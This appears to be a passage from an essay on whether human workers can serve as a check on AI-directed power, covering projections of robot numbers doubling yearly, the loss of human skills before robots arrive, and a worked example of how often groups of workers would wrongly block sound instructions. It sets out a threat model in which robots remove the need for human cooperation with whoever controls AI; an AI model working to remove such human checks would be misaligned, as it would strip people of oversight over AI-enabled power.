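Robots may replace workers directed by AI before any of this matters much. A government or company that had robots for all its physical work wouldn't need people to cooperate, however skilled they were.

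An appendix to Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion*, the newsletter version of Davidson and Hadshar's note, estimates how soon this could happen. Each year, American factories produce goods worth about half as much as their own buildings and equipment, so they would need about two years to produce goods of equal value. With AI to plan the work, this might take a year or less. The appendix therefore suggests that once robots can do all physical work, their number could at first double in about a year, though it also gives "a few years" as a more cautious figure.

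Factories had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots when Davidson and Hadshar wrote. If the number doubled every year, it would reach a billion in about 13 years. But they expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. If the growth rate doubled each time the number of robots doubled three times, it would reach a billion in less than six years.

This is a strong reason not to rely on directed workers as a permanent check, but a weaker reason to ignore them in the meantime, because people would help build the first of these robots and the factories that make them. If workers refused during those years, they could affect who controls the robots afterwards. Some people may already be helping, since the company behind RentAHuman says on its Y Combinator page that it uses the site to collect data for AI and robotics companies. An hour of such work is harmless, so it is hard to know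 when to refuse.

People's ability to check AI could also weaken before robots arrive, simply because robots are expected. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and workers have less reason to invest in a skill if they think a machine will soon replace it. An employer that expected to replace its postmen in six years would be even less willing to pay for them to practice without the software.

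### When refusing does harm

Sharp's theory applies to good orders as well as bad ones. In the late 1950s, officials in Virginia closed some public schools rather than obey court orders to integrate them. Davidson and Hadshar think cheap, abundant physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, so workers who delayed it by mistake could do a lot of harm.

Large numbers make mistaken refusals more common, for the same reason that they make it easier to catch a fault. Suppose that any one of 20 workers can stop an instruction, and that each of them wrongly objects to 1% of sound instructions. The group would then stop 18% of all sound instructions, and a hospital or a power station could hardly operate. It could require two objections instead. If the workers are independent and each still has a 15% chance of stopping a faulty instruction, the results are:

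| | One objection is enough | Two objections are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty instructions stopped | 96% | 82% |
| Sound instructions stopped | 18% | 1.7% |

Requiring a second objection prevents most needless stops and still catches most faults. But a worker who alone knows of a problem, such as the last postman who remembers that a bridge can't carry a loaded van, would be unable to stop the work. The pause button described earlier would avoid this wherever a short delay does little harm.
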